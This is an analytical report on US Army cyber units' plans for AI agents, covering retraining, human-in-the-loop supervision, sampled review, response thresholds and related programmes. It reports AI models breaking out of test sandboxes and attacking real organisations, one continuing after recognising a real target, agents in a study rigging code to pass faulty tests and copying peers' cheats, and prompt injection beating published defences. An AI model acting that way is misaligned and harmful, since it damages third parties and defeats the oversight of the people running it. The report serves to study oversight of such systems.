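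Four researchers at the Army Cyber Institute, a research centre at West Point, are worried about the last of these. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) point out that popular simulators for training defensive agents assume complete information about the network. On a real network, defenders see only part of what is happening, often late. An agent could therefore pass every task on its record in a sandbox and still do badly on the network at its first base.

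### What "retrains itself" could mean

Eubank said in August that after a correction, an agent "goes back in and retrains itself". By October, in Lawrence's paraphrase, humans were retraining the agents. Southwest Ledger quoted a vaguer Army press release, in which the agents' performance is "evaluated and incorporated into subsequent training". ARCYBER has not specified the retraining method.

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and on the text it receives while working. If an agent reports a server's nightly backup as data theft and a person tells it about the backup, that correction can change either the weights or the text.

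| Method | What would change | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The task force adds the corrected case to a set of examples and uses them to adjust the weights | The new version might overlook real thefts that resemble backups, on every network |
| Reinforcement learning | The agent repeats simulated missions, and software adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well | The agent might learn quirks of the simulation or the scoring |
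| Saved notes | The agent records the backup's time and reads the note on its next mission | The note might go out of date, or an intruder might edit it |
| New instructions or tools | A person rewrites the agent's instructions or the harness around the model | The agent might apply the instruction too broadly or ignore it |

Only the first two methods are retraining in the technical sense. Saving notes is the closest to something an agent could do by itself, and people can easily read and delete the notes. Dotterrer and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning takes a lot of data, and that agents trained this way often need retraining for a network of a different size. This is less of a problem for an agent built on a language model, because it can read a description of the new network. Eubank's complaints about the price of tokens suggest that ARCYBER's agents are built on language models.

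Whichever method ARCYBER uses, somebody has to check both the mistake and what the agent learns from it. If the agent decides for itself what it did wrong, it could draw the wrong conclusion and pass it on to every copy of itself.

### In the loop and on the loop

Eubank spoke in August of humans "in and on the loop", but in October only of humans in the loop. An agent with a human in the loop needs approval before it can, for example, disconnect a server that it concludes is infected. If the human is on the loop instead, the agent disconnects the server without waiting, and the supervisor can reconnect it if that was a mistake.

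Approving every action individually would quickly become impossible. If an agent took one action a second and a person needed a minute to judge each, that one agent would need 60 supervisors. People would instead have to approve batches of work, such as a search plan or a list of findings. Supervision on the loop, where a person monitors the agent and can intervene, removes the wait for approval but allows some damage before the person steps in. If a supervisor took 30 seconds to notice a problem, the agent would have taken another 30 actions, so this arrangement also needs a kill switch and an undo function.

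Ceder reports a daily check-in with a human team. That is enough for agents that only search records, because people can review the day's findings before anyone acts on them. If an agent could disconnect servers, a daily check-in would come too late to prevent a mistake. If Eubank's October statement was accurate, the agents either could not make such changes or needed separate approval for them.

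### Who sets the limits and who carries the risk

In August, Eubank said he and his colleagues met "each and every day" to decide what limits to put on the agents. For each risk, they asked whether a human should respond or an agent could. By October, Ceder was describing an ARCYBER governance board, which may be the same group under a more formal name.

Eubank said the command watches the agents and then decides which work they may do "on their own" and which still needs a person's involvement. Ceder's account of the board's decision is less clear, because the two options it gives, letting an agent continue a task "without human intervention" or letting it "work unsupervised", sound like the same thing. The board presumably decides task by task, so one agent might search traffic records freely but need approval to write a detection rule.

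ARCYBER has not published the board's members, criteria or decisions. The membership matters because Task Force Lexington builds and trains the agents and has reason to want them in use. If most board members came from the task force, they would be judging their own work. Someone from the units that own the networks would have more reason to ask what happens when an agent is wrong.

"Right now, today, humans are all responsible for risk," Eubank told the August panel, but he did not say which humans. If an agent wrongly cleared an infected server, the blame could fall on the analyst who approved its report, the officer who assigned the mission or the board that widened its permissions.

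He also did not explain how an agent could "answer" a risk. No one can discipline a program or relieve it of duty, so giving an agent a risk to answer can only mean deciding in advance that it may act without asking. The people who gave that permission would still be responsible for the result. Dotterrer and colleagues argue that existing rules do not settle such questions because the drafters were thinking of human decision-makers or narrow tools under direct supervision.

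They also describe a vicious circle in which commanders will not use agents they don't trust, but the military cannot write good rules for agents without experience of using them. Expanding the agents' role gradually, as ARCYBER plans to do, is a reasonable way out, provided that ARCYBER records the agents' mistakes and near misses as well as their successes.

### Reducing the guardrails in steps

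Eubank told the October conference that ARCYBER based its guardrails on what people had learned from years of running, defending and attacking networks. He said the question now was "how do we incrementally reduce the guardrails over time?" but did not list any steps. A sensible order would start with the tasks where a mistake would do the least harm. Agents would first read copied records, then read live ones, then propose changes, and then make changes that are easy to reverse.

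Earlier in the year, officials had discussed a different reason for giving agents more freedom. After the April tabletop exercise, Eubank told his staff they needed to work out a "risk acceptance continuum" for agents. Pugh, the Army's cyber adviser, suggested that a conflict might bring "a different risk appetite than in normal peacetime", according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. He also wanted agents that both detect an attack and respond to it.

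Under the October plan, agents earn more freedom by performing well, but the April idea could give it to them because the threat had grown. In a war, agents might receive permissions they had never used while their networks were under unfamiliar kinds of attack. ARCYBER could reduce this danger by having agents practise with the wartime permissions in its sandbox beforehand.

How ARCYBER enforces a limit on its agents matters as much as where it sets the limit. A written instruction not to change settings works only if the agent follows it. If the agent's account lacks permission to change settings, the agent would have to get around the network's own controls to change them.

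### The choice of AI models

Eubank avoided commercial frontier models partly because of token costs and a lack of AI governance. He told DefenseScoop that he also wanted to show the work was possible without the larger companies, although industry still supports it. He said that without governance "we're going to price ourselves out of business", so he may have been thinking at least partly of controls on spending rather than on safety.

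If 100 agents searched all day, each processing a million tokens an hour at $5 per million, they would cost $12,000 a day, or about $4.4 million a year. These figures are invented, and real prices vary widely, but the bill grows with each extra agent and each extra record the agents read. Other Army officials share the concern, as the title of Lawrence's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) shows.

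If ARCYBER ran its own models, it would avoid that bill but be limited by its hardware, and Eubank expects never to have enough computing power. Agents that supervise others would need the same machines. If ARCYBER had room for 100 agents and assigned 50 to check the other 50, it would halve the amount of searching.

The choice probably makes the agents less capable. In the intrusion test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-6-Astra found enough evidence for about four times as many of the attacker's actions as one of the weaker models did. GPT-5's results in the Stanford-led penetration test varied with the harness, the software around the model, which suggests that a good harness can make up part of such a gap. ARCYBER builds its own harnesses, so it could gain a good deal by improving them.

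A model that ARCYBER ran itself would also have advantages. It could work on a network with no internet connection, and no supplier could change it without warning. The task force could adjust the model's weights directly, which would make real retraining easier. But ARCYBER has not named its models. Ruling out "commercial frontier models" excludes the big companies' most capable products and leaves open free downloadable models, smaller commercial ones and models made for the government.

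### How far an agent resembles a trainee

"We're treating each one of these agents just like a human operator," Eubank said in October. The comparison works well for deciding what an agent can access. A commander would not give a new analyst control of a base's servers in the first week and has no reason to give it to a new agent.

A qualification record written for people is a less reliable guide to what an agent will do than to what a person will do. A trainee who can investigate a difficult break-in can almost certainly read a clock correctly, but agents have a less predictable mix of strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the risks of the company's models, wrote in August that agents can take in large amounts of information instantly and still make things up. The record may leave out tasks that no human analyst would fail but an agent might.

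Guardrails drawn from human experience have the same problem, since they work best against human mistakes. An analyst who misreads a record may waste an afternoon, but an agent might repeat the error on 2,000 computers in a morning, and all its copies might do the same.

Supervisors can also ask a human trainee to explain a decision. An agent will give an explanation too, but it may leave out what caused the decision. Dotterrer and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle in network defence, because an operator who doesn't understand an action can't judge whether to stop it.

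Agents can also be deceived in ways that would rarely work on a person. They read instructions and evidence as one stream of text, so an intruder can hide a command in a file or a log for the agent to follow. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which researchers from several AI companies got past 12 published defences against this kind of attack, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them. At the April exercise, participants discussed how the Army might lure and manipulate an enemy's agents, according to Axios, and Eubank said the Army was at a "very nascent stage" of working out how to defend its own AI.

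### Agents that left their test environments

The worst publicly known failures of supervision in 2026 happened at AI companies. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The models had broken out of an isolated test environment. OpenAI said they were trying to complete the cybersecurity tests it had set them, and it had seen warning signs weeks earlier (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*).

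Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations in total, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open, and for much of the time the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic regards this mainly as an operational failure, an interpretation that also places less blame on its models. The European Commission had asked both companies for information and was still assessing their replies in early December, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Formal investigations could open that month or in January.

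ARCYBER trains its agents in a sandbox and then moves some of them to a live network, so an agent that has spent weeks on simulated intrusions might similarly mistake a real server for another exercise. Even an agent that recognises a real target might not stop. In the three Anthropic incidents, the oldest model involved continued its attack after realising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic cautions against drawing a trend from three cases.

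Lawrence mentions the companies' incidents, then reports that Eubank said none of ARCYBER's agents "have strayed to this point" and credited the command's "tight framework". The claim is plausible, since the agents have narrow roles and probably use weaker models. The hunting agents also have less reason to break into anything than models taking a hacking test. The red-team and exploitation agents are closer to the companies' cases because their role is to attack.

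But the assurance depends on how well ARCYBER checks for straying, and Eubank did not define straying or describe the checks. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, and the company found them only when it went looking in July. The two victims it managed to contact had noticed nothing. A command that read only its agents' daily reports could easily miss an agent that had gone somewhere it should not.

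### What a sample of the agents' work would reveal

People cannot read everything that fast agents do, so they may have to check a sample. Suppose that an agent makes 10 errors in a day and a reviewer checks a random 5% of its actions. Each error has a 95% chance of escaping the sample. The chance that the reviewer sees at least one is therefore:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, or about 40%

On most days, the reviewer would see no errors and might conclude that the agent was doing well. The table shows how the chance varies.

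| Share of actions checked | Chance of seeing a single error | Chance of seeing at least one of 10 | Chance of seeing at least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 25% | 25% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If the reviewer missed one in five, the 40% would fall to about 34%.

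Sampling therefore works well for finding bad habits but is unreliable for catching a rare, serious act. Reviewers reading a random 5% of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have read about 7,050 and had only a 26% chance of seeing any of the six bad ones. ARCYBER would do better to have people check every action that changes a network and every attempt to reach a system outside the mission, and sample the harmless searches.

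### Whether agents can check one another

Agents could also review all of each other's work, which an all-agent team would have to do to some extent. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, tested a risk of this arrangement in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for every round it worked.

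The agents had to solve programming problems. One test for each problem was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade the agents to get around the tests. An agent could stay honest by submitting correct code and failing, or by reporting the faulty test. It cheated if it wrote code to pass that test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected. In most experiments the agents could also read a record of their teammates' work. The table gives results from several experiments with the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

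| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the reviewed cheats also cheated. Vaid describes no comparison group in that experiment, so it is uncertain how much of this cheating came from seeing the earlier cheats. Elsewhere, 44% of lone agents cheated after reading one sentence saying that the system accepted code that passed the tests, compared with 6% of agents that saw an empty record without that sentence.

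Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in these networks cheated, so the effect depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model. The other OpenAI models and two small downloadable ones also copied accepted cheats, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never did. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. ARCYBER would need to run similar experiments on the models it has chosen.

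Vaid's agents wrote code and did not hunt for intruders, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. But something similar could happen on a protection team. Suppose a system counts an alarm as resolved once an agent marks it harmless. One agent starts marking alarms harmless without opening the logs, and the shared record shows its work as accepted. Other agents could copy the shortcut, and the team would appear to be getting faster.

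Vaid found that a warning from an honest agent greatly reduced cheating if it came early. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two warnings. In another experiment, 82% still cheated after a warning when the system had already accepted the cheat. Vaid recommends hidden tests before the system accepts any work. On a protection team, people could add known intrusions to the queue of alarms and accept an agent's batch only if it had caught them.

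In these results, agents were more likely to cheat on a new problem if they had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% for agents that had not). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. Starting a new agent for each mission, with notes that a person has read, might stop some bad habits from carrying over. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat that gets into training data would do lasting harm.

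The most important finding for an all-agent team is that the same model can behave well alone and badly in a group. Anderson gives a similar warning, based on real cases, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*: a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its members, and copies of the same agent may go wrong together. The tests for a job qualification record cover one agent in one role, so before ARCYBER reduced the guardrails on a whole team, it would have to test the agents together, with the shared records and reviewers they would use on a mission.

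## Human-staffed teams that already use AI tools

ARCYBER can also gain speed by having human-staffed teams use AI tools. Soldiers on and around its Cyber Protection Teams already use AI to draft plans, search logs and watch for suspicious activity. These tools differ less from Task Force Lexington's agents than it may sound, because people were still checking all of the agents' work in October 2026, as Ceder reported. The main difference is that the agents choose the next step themselves, whereas soldiers make that choice when they use the tools.

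In August 2025 ARCYBER's roadmap began with AI-assisted operations and reached "semi-autonomous digital agents" by 2033, according to Alliance for Fort Gordon's *Forging the Future* (2025), which summarizes one of the command's own articles. GHOSTCREW, which Barrett introduced the same month, is an AI-assisted tool. It uses AI simulations to predict routes of attack for the Army's red teams, whose members make the final decision, FedTech reported. About eight months later the command set up Task Force Lexington. The summary doesn't define "semi-autonomous", so it is hard to tell how far ahead of the roadmap ARCYBER now is.

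### Drafting plans in the 179th team

The 179th Cyber Protection Team draws its soldiers from the Army National Guard, a mostly part-time force, in Nebraska, Missouri and Arkansas. According to KFOR News' *NE Army Guard Deploys Cyber Team* (2019), the team formed in October 2017 and left for its first deployment, a year around Washington supporting Cyber Command, with 19 soldiers. That is about half the standard 39.

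In February 2026 the team practised defending the networks that an army would need in a major war. These networks supported deployment planning, aviation, logistics and medical facilities, according to *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training* (Hull, 2026). The soldiers used AI tools, including Google's Gemini, to break down planning problems and organise large amounts of technical and operational data. The tools also helped them write risk management plans and mission defence plans, which set out how to protect the computers a mission depends on. The soldiers reviewed and validated everything the tools produced.

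Hull is an Army major writing for ARCYBER, so this is the command's own account. Hull writes that the tools sped up the planning but reports no measured results, such as how long it took with or without them, or how many mistakes the soldiers corrected.

AI may also have played a smaller part than the article's title suggests. The caption to Hull's photograph *179th DET 2 (Arkansas)* (2026) gives the event's main focus as reviewing the planning process for cyber defence in large-scale combat. *Industrial Control Protection Training* (2026) shows the Missouri soldiers discussing how to protect industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps. The caption to *Training on AI integration topics* (2026) mentions "training topic discussions" about AI and other tools, so part of the AI work was discussion.

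Drafting is a sensible place to start because a bad draft does no harm until somebody acts on it, but reviewers can find some errors much more easily than others. For example, if Gemini drafts a defence plan for a military hospital and assigns the pharmacy's server to the wrong building, a soldier who knows the site will notice. If the draft omits the computer that controls the backup generator, the soldier will notice only by comparing the draft with a separate list of the hospital's systems. Hull does not describe how the soldiers checked the drafts.

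In the exercise, a protection team used AI for planning, a job for which ARCYBER has not announced an agent. The soldiers ran the exercise, and nothing the AI wrote counted until they approved it, so the exercise provides no evidence about agents working without a human crew.

### Asking questions of the Army's logs

ARCYBER has also added AI to Gabriel Nimbus, the big data platform that its soldiers use to defend networks, monitor users' activity and hunt for intruders. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026) reports that the platform is very good at collecting data, but that analysts had trouble making sense of so much of it quickly. The command responded with two tools, NimbusAI and GuardianGPT.

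Soldiers talk to GuardianGPT. NimbusAI is an "intelligent workflow engine", which probably means it runs the series of searches needed to answer a question. Together, they let an analyst ask about the Army's network data in ordinary English and get back a briefing suitable for a commander. Garrett does not explain further how the work is divided between the tools or say how many people use them.

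Asking a question in plain English is easier than writing a database query, but it leaves unstated some choices that the query would make explicit. If an analyst asks which computers at a depot sent data abroad last night, the software has to set a start time and time zone for "last night" and either include or exclude connections to an American cloud company's server in Ireland. The resulting list will look tidy even if one of those choices is wrong. If GuardianGPT shows the query along with the answer, a trained analyst can catch the error, but someone who has never written such a query probably can't.

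Capt. Ryan Brown, who leads integration work on the platform, told Garrett that NimbusAI "empowers one analyst to act as many". No figure for time saved supports this. How many analysts one person could replace depends on how much of the day searching used to take. If an analyst spends 60% of the time searching and the rest judging results and talking to the network's owner, and the tools cut the searching to a tenth, the gain is:

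1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.06) ≈ 2.2

One analyst would then do the work of about two. Even with instant searches, an analyst could do the work of ten only if searching had previously taken up 90% of the day. Some analysts may well spend that much time searching on a platform that holds petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), but the time needed for judging and talking soon limits any further gain.

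More importantly, Brown said that with NimbusAI, the soldier moves from digging through data to "assessing an already-identified threat". If this is accurate, the software has taken over much of the searching that a network analyst or host analyst does. A soldier who works from its results can throw out false alarms but won't see the attacks it missed. If intruders had taken over ten computers and NimbusAI identified seven, even a perfect reviewer would miss the other three. ARCYBER could reduce this risk by having analysts spend part of each week searching without the tool and comparing their findings with its results.

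Garrett's article also comes from ARCYBER, and Brown helps to run the platform he describes. The article is slightly more informative than Hull's about a team without people, because Brown says the software searches before a person gets involved. Garrett does not give two useful figures, the share of NimbusAI's identified threats that proved real and the number of intrusions that analysts later found without it.

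### Watching for intruders who use ordinary tools

ARCYBER's older tool, Panoptic Junction, grew out of guidance that Barrett gave in early 2023 to simplify the workforce's jobs and automate tasks that people find hard to get right. A team of cyber and AI specialists from across the Army looked for the best place to apply the guidance and chose continuous monitoring, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD using Army tool to fulfill directive under AI executive order*. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton built the prototype from off-the-shelf AI systems, which Barrett said had kept the price "very reasonable".

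Panoptic Junction soon gained a second purpose. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the Defense Department to test whether AI could help find and fix weaknesses in important government systems, and Cyber Command chose the project for the test.

The tool works in two stages. The first reads the department's records on how it authorised each computer system, along with intelligence about current threats, and ranks the risks most relevant to that system's design. The second uses the ranking to search the system's event logs for unusual or malicious activity. For example, if the records show that administrators manage a base's fuel system remotely, and hackers have recently been abusing remote management, the first stage should rank that risk highly and the second should look for odd remote commands.

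This design makes the search more focused than one that treats every log alike, but it also makes the search depend on up-to-date authorisation records. If someone adds a server without updating the record, the first stage might give that server no priority.

The developers paid particular attention to "living off the land", in which an intruder uses a system's own legitimate tools instead of bringing in malicious software. The fictional hackers at the training base used this technique. In May 2023, after the project had begun, the public learned of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had used it inside American infrastructure. The Army then adapted one of the prototype's two main test scenarios to imitate the group.

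Trials began in April 2024. FedTech later reported that the prototype had an 87% success rate at detecting malicious activity, the only performance figure for any of the tools in these four cases. The magazine belongs to CDW, a technology seller, and doesn't specify whether 87% refers to whole attacks or to single actions within them. The difference is large. If it refers to single actions, and the tool's misses are unrelated to one another, the chance of noticing at least one of an intruder's three actions is:

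1 − 0.13³ ≈ 0.998, or 99.8%

The chance of noticing all ten of an intruder's actions would be 0.87¹⁰, or about 25%. Like GPT-6-Astra in the test by Wang and colleagues, such a tool would be better at detecting an intrusion than at listing everything the intruder had done. In practice, misses would probably be related, because an intruder who has found a method that escapes notice will keep using it. The chance of noticing at least one action and the chance of noticing all ten would then both move closer to 87%.

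Barrett defended the misses in DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot*, saying they were all "either unsuccessful attacks or behaviors that could be categorized as benign". Such misses can still matter. A failed attack is still evidence that somebody is on the network and may try again, and an intruder who lives off the land, using legitimate tools already on the system, is trying to produce behaviour that people categorise as benign.

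No false-alarm rate has been published to accompany the 87% figure. The rate was evidently high enough to matter, because Barrett listed reducing false positives among the aims of the next trial, a 12-month pilot with Cyber Command that followed the prototype in late 2024. Around the same time, Morgan Adamski, Cyber Command's executive director, praised the tool for working at speeds that human analysts "would not come close to", but gave no figures.

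In August 2025, when that pilot should have been well under way, FedTech reported that ARCYBER was expanding the tool into a 12-month "production pilot". This may have been a second pilot or a late start to the first. No results are public. A year later, Pugh told the TechNet Augusta conference that Panoptic Junction "does a really good job of identifying potential threats" and asked how the Army could let it act on them, according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. He also raised the idea of using "deception agents", presumably to mislead intruders.

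Reporters rather than ARCYBER wrote the articles about Panoptic Junction, but everything positive about its performance comes from officials responsible for the tool or for the wider programme. The articles are still the best evidence in this group about software that searches without a person directing each query, because the tool's main job is continuous monitoring. That evidence covers only detection, since the Army was still working out how the tool might respond to what it found more than two years after the first trials. Panoptic Junction also monitors systems permanently, unlike a visiting team.

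### Planning a hunt with four agents

Aegis-4 is closer in form to the planned agent team, because it divides one job among several agents. Maj. Gabrielle Nesburg of the US Air Force built the prototype during a fellowship at Carnegie Mellon University, with help from its Software Engineering Institute. *Agentic AI Analysis from a CMIST National Security Fellow* (Weingartner, 2026) reports that Nesburg had spent nearly a decade working between intelligence and cyber operations, and had concluded that defenders' main problem was a lack of clarity about what they were trying to find out and why, rather than a shortage of data.

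Teams often start with an aim as vague as "find malicious activity" and then collect far more data than they can use. Aegis-4 works on the stage before collection. The table's first two columns follow Nesburg's description of the agents. The example and the comparison with a human team are illustrations.

| Agent | Its job | Example at an airfield | Closest human position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describe the setting of the mission | Aircraft cannot fly unless the fuel-order server works | Mission element lead |
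| 2 | Write questions whose answers would affect a decision | Has anyone outside the fuel office changed an order this month? | All-source analyst |
| 3 | Link each question to an adversary's behaviour and the records that would reveal it | Use of a stolen password, visible in the server's log-in records | Network and host analysts |
| 4 | Check that sensors are in the right places to collect those records | The only sensor watches the internet connection, so the server needs its own | Network technician |

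ARCYBER has not announced an agent for three of the four positions in the last column. Aegis-4 therefore suggests how software might cover some of the positions that lack one.

In a chain of agents, a mistake by one can also carry through to the rest. If the first agent wrongly decides that the airfield's payroll matters most, the other three can make no errors of their own and still produce a detailed plan to protect the wrong server. If each agent were right 90% of the time (an invented figure) and none corrected another, the whole plan would be right 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the time. A person should therefore check the first agent's answer before the second begins. The error would be harder to spot in the finished plan, where the details would be consistent with it.

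Nesburg tried the prototype with Air Force and Army participants, apparently at a January 2026 hackathon in San Antonio that Cyber Command's AI Task Force helped to lead. Operators and analysts ran their usual planning methods alongside Aegis-4 and compared the two. This test is better designed than any ARCYBER has described for the tools above, because it compares the AI with the people who now do the work. But Weingartner gives no scores, so it is unclear whether the agents' plans were better, worse or only quicker. The military leaders who saw demonstrations wanted to know how to validate the output, how to keep people overseeing it, and how it performs in real settings.

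The account comes from the university that hosted the work and relies on Nesburg and her mentor, Anand Rao, who praised how quickly she built a working system. Nesburg meant Aegis-4 to complement human judgement and kept people in charge of it. The trial shows that someone has built a working prototype in which agents hand planning tasks to one another, but it provides little other evidence about agents working without a human crew. The system stops before the hunt starts, so the trial did not test whether agents could carry out the plan.

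Four months later, *How Unfocused Defensive Strategies Just Get Worse With AI* (Forisha, 2026) made a much bolder claim, that Aegis-4 "compresses months of mission planning into a single day". The page, which introduces a podcast interview with Nesburg by the security company RADICL, describes the system as an automated planning pipeline for Cyber Protection Teams but gives no data and no starting point for the "months". For comparison, Wleklinski and colleagues' best case for a whole mission was 28 days. Aegis-4 might well draft in a day what a staff drafts in weeks, but the commander and the network's owner would still have to approve the plan.

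## Project Griffin and ECHOTRIBBLE: two other Army projects for AI agents

Two other Army projects for AI agents were in the news in October 2026. Both involve ARCYBER, so either is easy to mistake for the planned all-agent team. Under Project Griffin, the Army is buying software that would respond automatically to attacks on its own networks. ECHOTRIBBLE is a programme for agents that would mainly attack other people's networks.

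### The April exercise

Project Griffin grew out of the tabletop exercise that the Army held with technology companies at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a half-day event for 14 executives from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Lawrence later said 15 companies took part, perhaps confusing it with a broader AI exercise in September 2025 that about 15 chief executives attended.

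The scenario was a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific. The Army asked the executives how agents could improve the defence of its networks, and how to deal with the weaknesses that come from running old and new equipment side by side. Officials told Axios that the exercise was about securing networks, not using AI to attack. The group also discussed which processes the Army could eventually automate completely, and looked for policy gaps that might delay the use of AI. Eubank took away 19 items to work on, none of which was a specific product.

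Pugh, the Army's cyber adviser, told AFCEA's August conference that the exercise had produced about 20 possible capabilities, which the Army narrowed to three. These three form the Army Rapid Development of Cyber Defense Systems programme, or ARDS (AFCEA spells it "ARDIS"). One is Project Griffin. Another would let Panoptic Junction, the monitoring tool, act on the threats it finds. The third would use agents as "purple teams", which combine the work of attackers and defenders, to assess the security of the Army's network and its suppliers. Pugh did not include Task Force Lexington's agents among the three.

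### What the Army asked companies to build

In August the Army published a solicitation for an "Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node", or IRON. According to Lawrence's August article, the main requirements are that IRON take in data from the Army's network sensors, separate real threats from false alarms, and order a defensive action. IRON would send the order as a command to security software that the Army already uses, such as Microsoft Defender or Tychon (a product for managing computers), and that software would carry it out. For now there are seven kinds of command, ranging from a temporary firewall block to a vulnerability patch.

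Administrators would control IRON mainly through "confidence thresholds", which determine how strongly it may respond at each level of confidence. They would also have a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions at the higher response levels within seconds, and an "undo" function that reverses commands already sent. IRON would record everything it did.

Suppose that at 3:07 a.m. a laptop in an Army vehicle workshop connects to an internet address that has just appeared in a warning about stolen passwords. The administrators have allowed IRON to block an address for 12 hours if it is at least 40% confident of an attack, and to patch a program if it is at least 90% confident. (These thresholds are invented, because the press reports give none.) A network sensor records the connection, and Defender reports that an outdated program made it. IRON estimates a 62% chance of an attack and tells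 Defender to block the address, which the administrators' limits allow it to do without a person's approval.

A few minutes later, a second laptop makes the same connection. IRON's confidence rises to 93%, and it schedules a patch for both laptops. The night administrator knows that the workshop's engine tester works only with the old version of the program, and stops the patch with the kill switch. At eight o'clock the mechanics complain that they can't order parts. Another administrator reads the record, finds that a parts supplier has moved its website to the blocked address, and removes the block.

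All the safeguards worked in this example, but the kill switch was useful only because someone who knew about the engine tester was watching. The undo function restored the connection but did not recover the morning's lost orders. A patch could be harder to reverse than a block. If the new version of the program had converted the workshop's records to a new format, for example, reinstalling the old version might not make them readable again.

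### Where to set a threshold

The right threshold depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is real, *L* the loss that a correct response prevents, and *C* the cost of responding to something harmless. A response is worthwhile on average if:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which is the same as:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If a mistaken block loses the workshop 4 hours of work and a correct one saves 6 hours of repairs, the threshold is 4 ÷ (4 + 6), or 40%. If a mistaken patch disables the engine tester for 90 hours and a correct one saves 10 hours, the threshold is 90%. Using one threshold for all seven commands would therefore make little sense.

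A war could also change the limits without any change in the software. If the workshop would lose 36 hours to an intrusion instead of 6, the threshold for a block falls to 4 ÷ 40, or 10%. A block made at just over 10% confidence would then be worthwhile on average, even though almost nine out of ten such blocks would hit harmless traffic. The "different risk appetite" that Pugh expects in a conflict could mean something like this.

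All of this assumes that IRON's confidence is accurate. If it were right only half the time when it reported 93% confidence, it would install many patches that did more harm than good. Overconfidence is a serious danger because attacks are so rare among ordinary events. Administrators could check for it by comparing the confidence levels in IRON's records with what each alert turned out to be.

An attacker might also cause false alarms on purpose, so that IRON blocks something the Army needs. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, told the August conference that if the agents themselves are vulnerable and an adversary attacks them, "now we're exposed".

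### Two companies and $2.6 million

Companies had about a week to respond to the solicitation. On 19 August Pugh expected it to appear the next day or soon after, and the deadline was 27 August. According to Lawrence, Pugh said at the October conference that the Army still received more than 100 submissions, which it cut to ten and then to two. Pugh expected to announce the winners that Friday, 16 October, but the Army did not name them until the week of 26 October.

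The winners were Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, a technology services company. Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*, puts the combined value of the pilot at $2.6 million, a small amount for a system meant to protect the Army's networks. At the invented price used earlier, $12,000 a day for 100 agents that search all day, the whole amount would pay for about 217 days of processing. Sok had already warned companies not to present a pilot that "looks great" and then bring an inflated bill for tokens.

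A World Wide Technology executive wrote on LinkedIn that the company was working with a partner, Crogl, on a prototype to connect AI agents to the tools and data that cyber teams use. Harper's article does not specify Amazon's part of the work or the AI models that either company will use. Amazon sells access to several companies' frontier models, so Griffin could use the kind of model that Task Force Lexington has avoided.

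Col. David Bergmann, the Army's project manager for cyber warfare, is responsible for the pilot. Eubank said in October that ARCYBER's Task Force Secure, under a lieutenant colonel, would run the finished capability. Neither Lawrence nor Harper explains how Task Force Secure will work with Task Force Lexington.

After the April exercise, the Army said it intended to pilot promising tools within 30 to 90 days. It published the solicitation about 115 days after the exercise and announced the winners after six months. If the 90 days are counted from that announcement, the target would fall in late January 2027. Eubank had said in April that the Army needed to distinguish "human speed, machine speed and organizational speed", and Griffin's progress so far has been limited by organisational speed.

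### ECHOTRIBBLE

A week after Eubank described the all-agent team, The Intercept, an investigative news site, reported that ARCYBER was also planning agents for attack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) drew on documents the command had circulated to potential contractors, which describe tools for "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". In a question-and-answer document, ARCYBER told companies that the programme was "primarily focused" on offensive missions and that neutralising a target could mean temporarily or completely disabling it, or deleting it.

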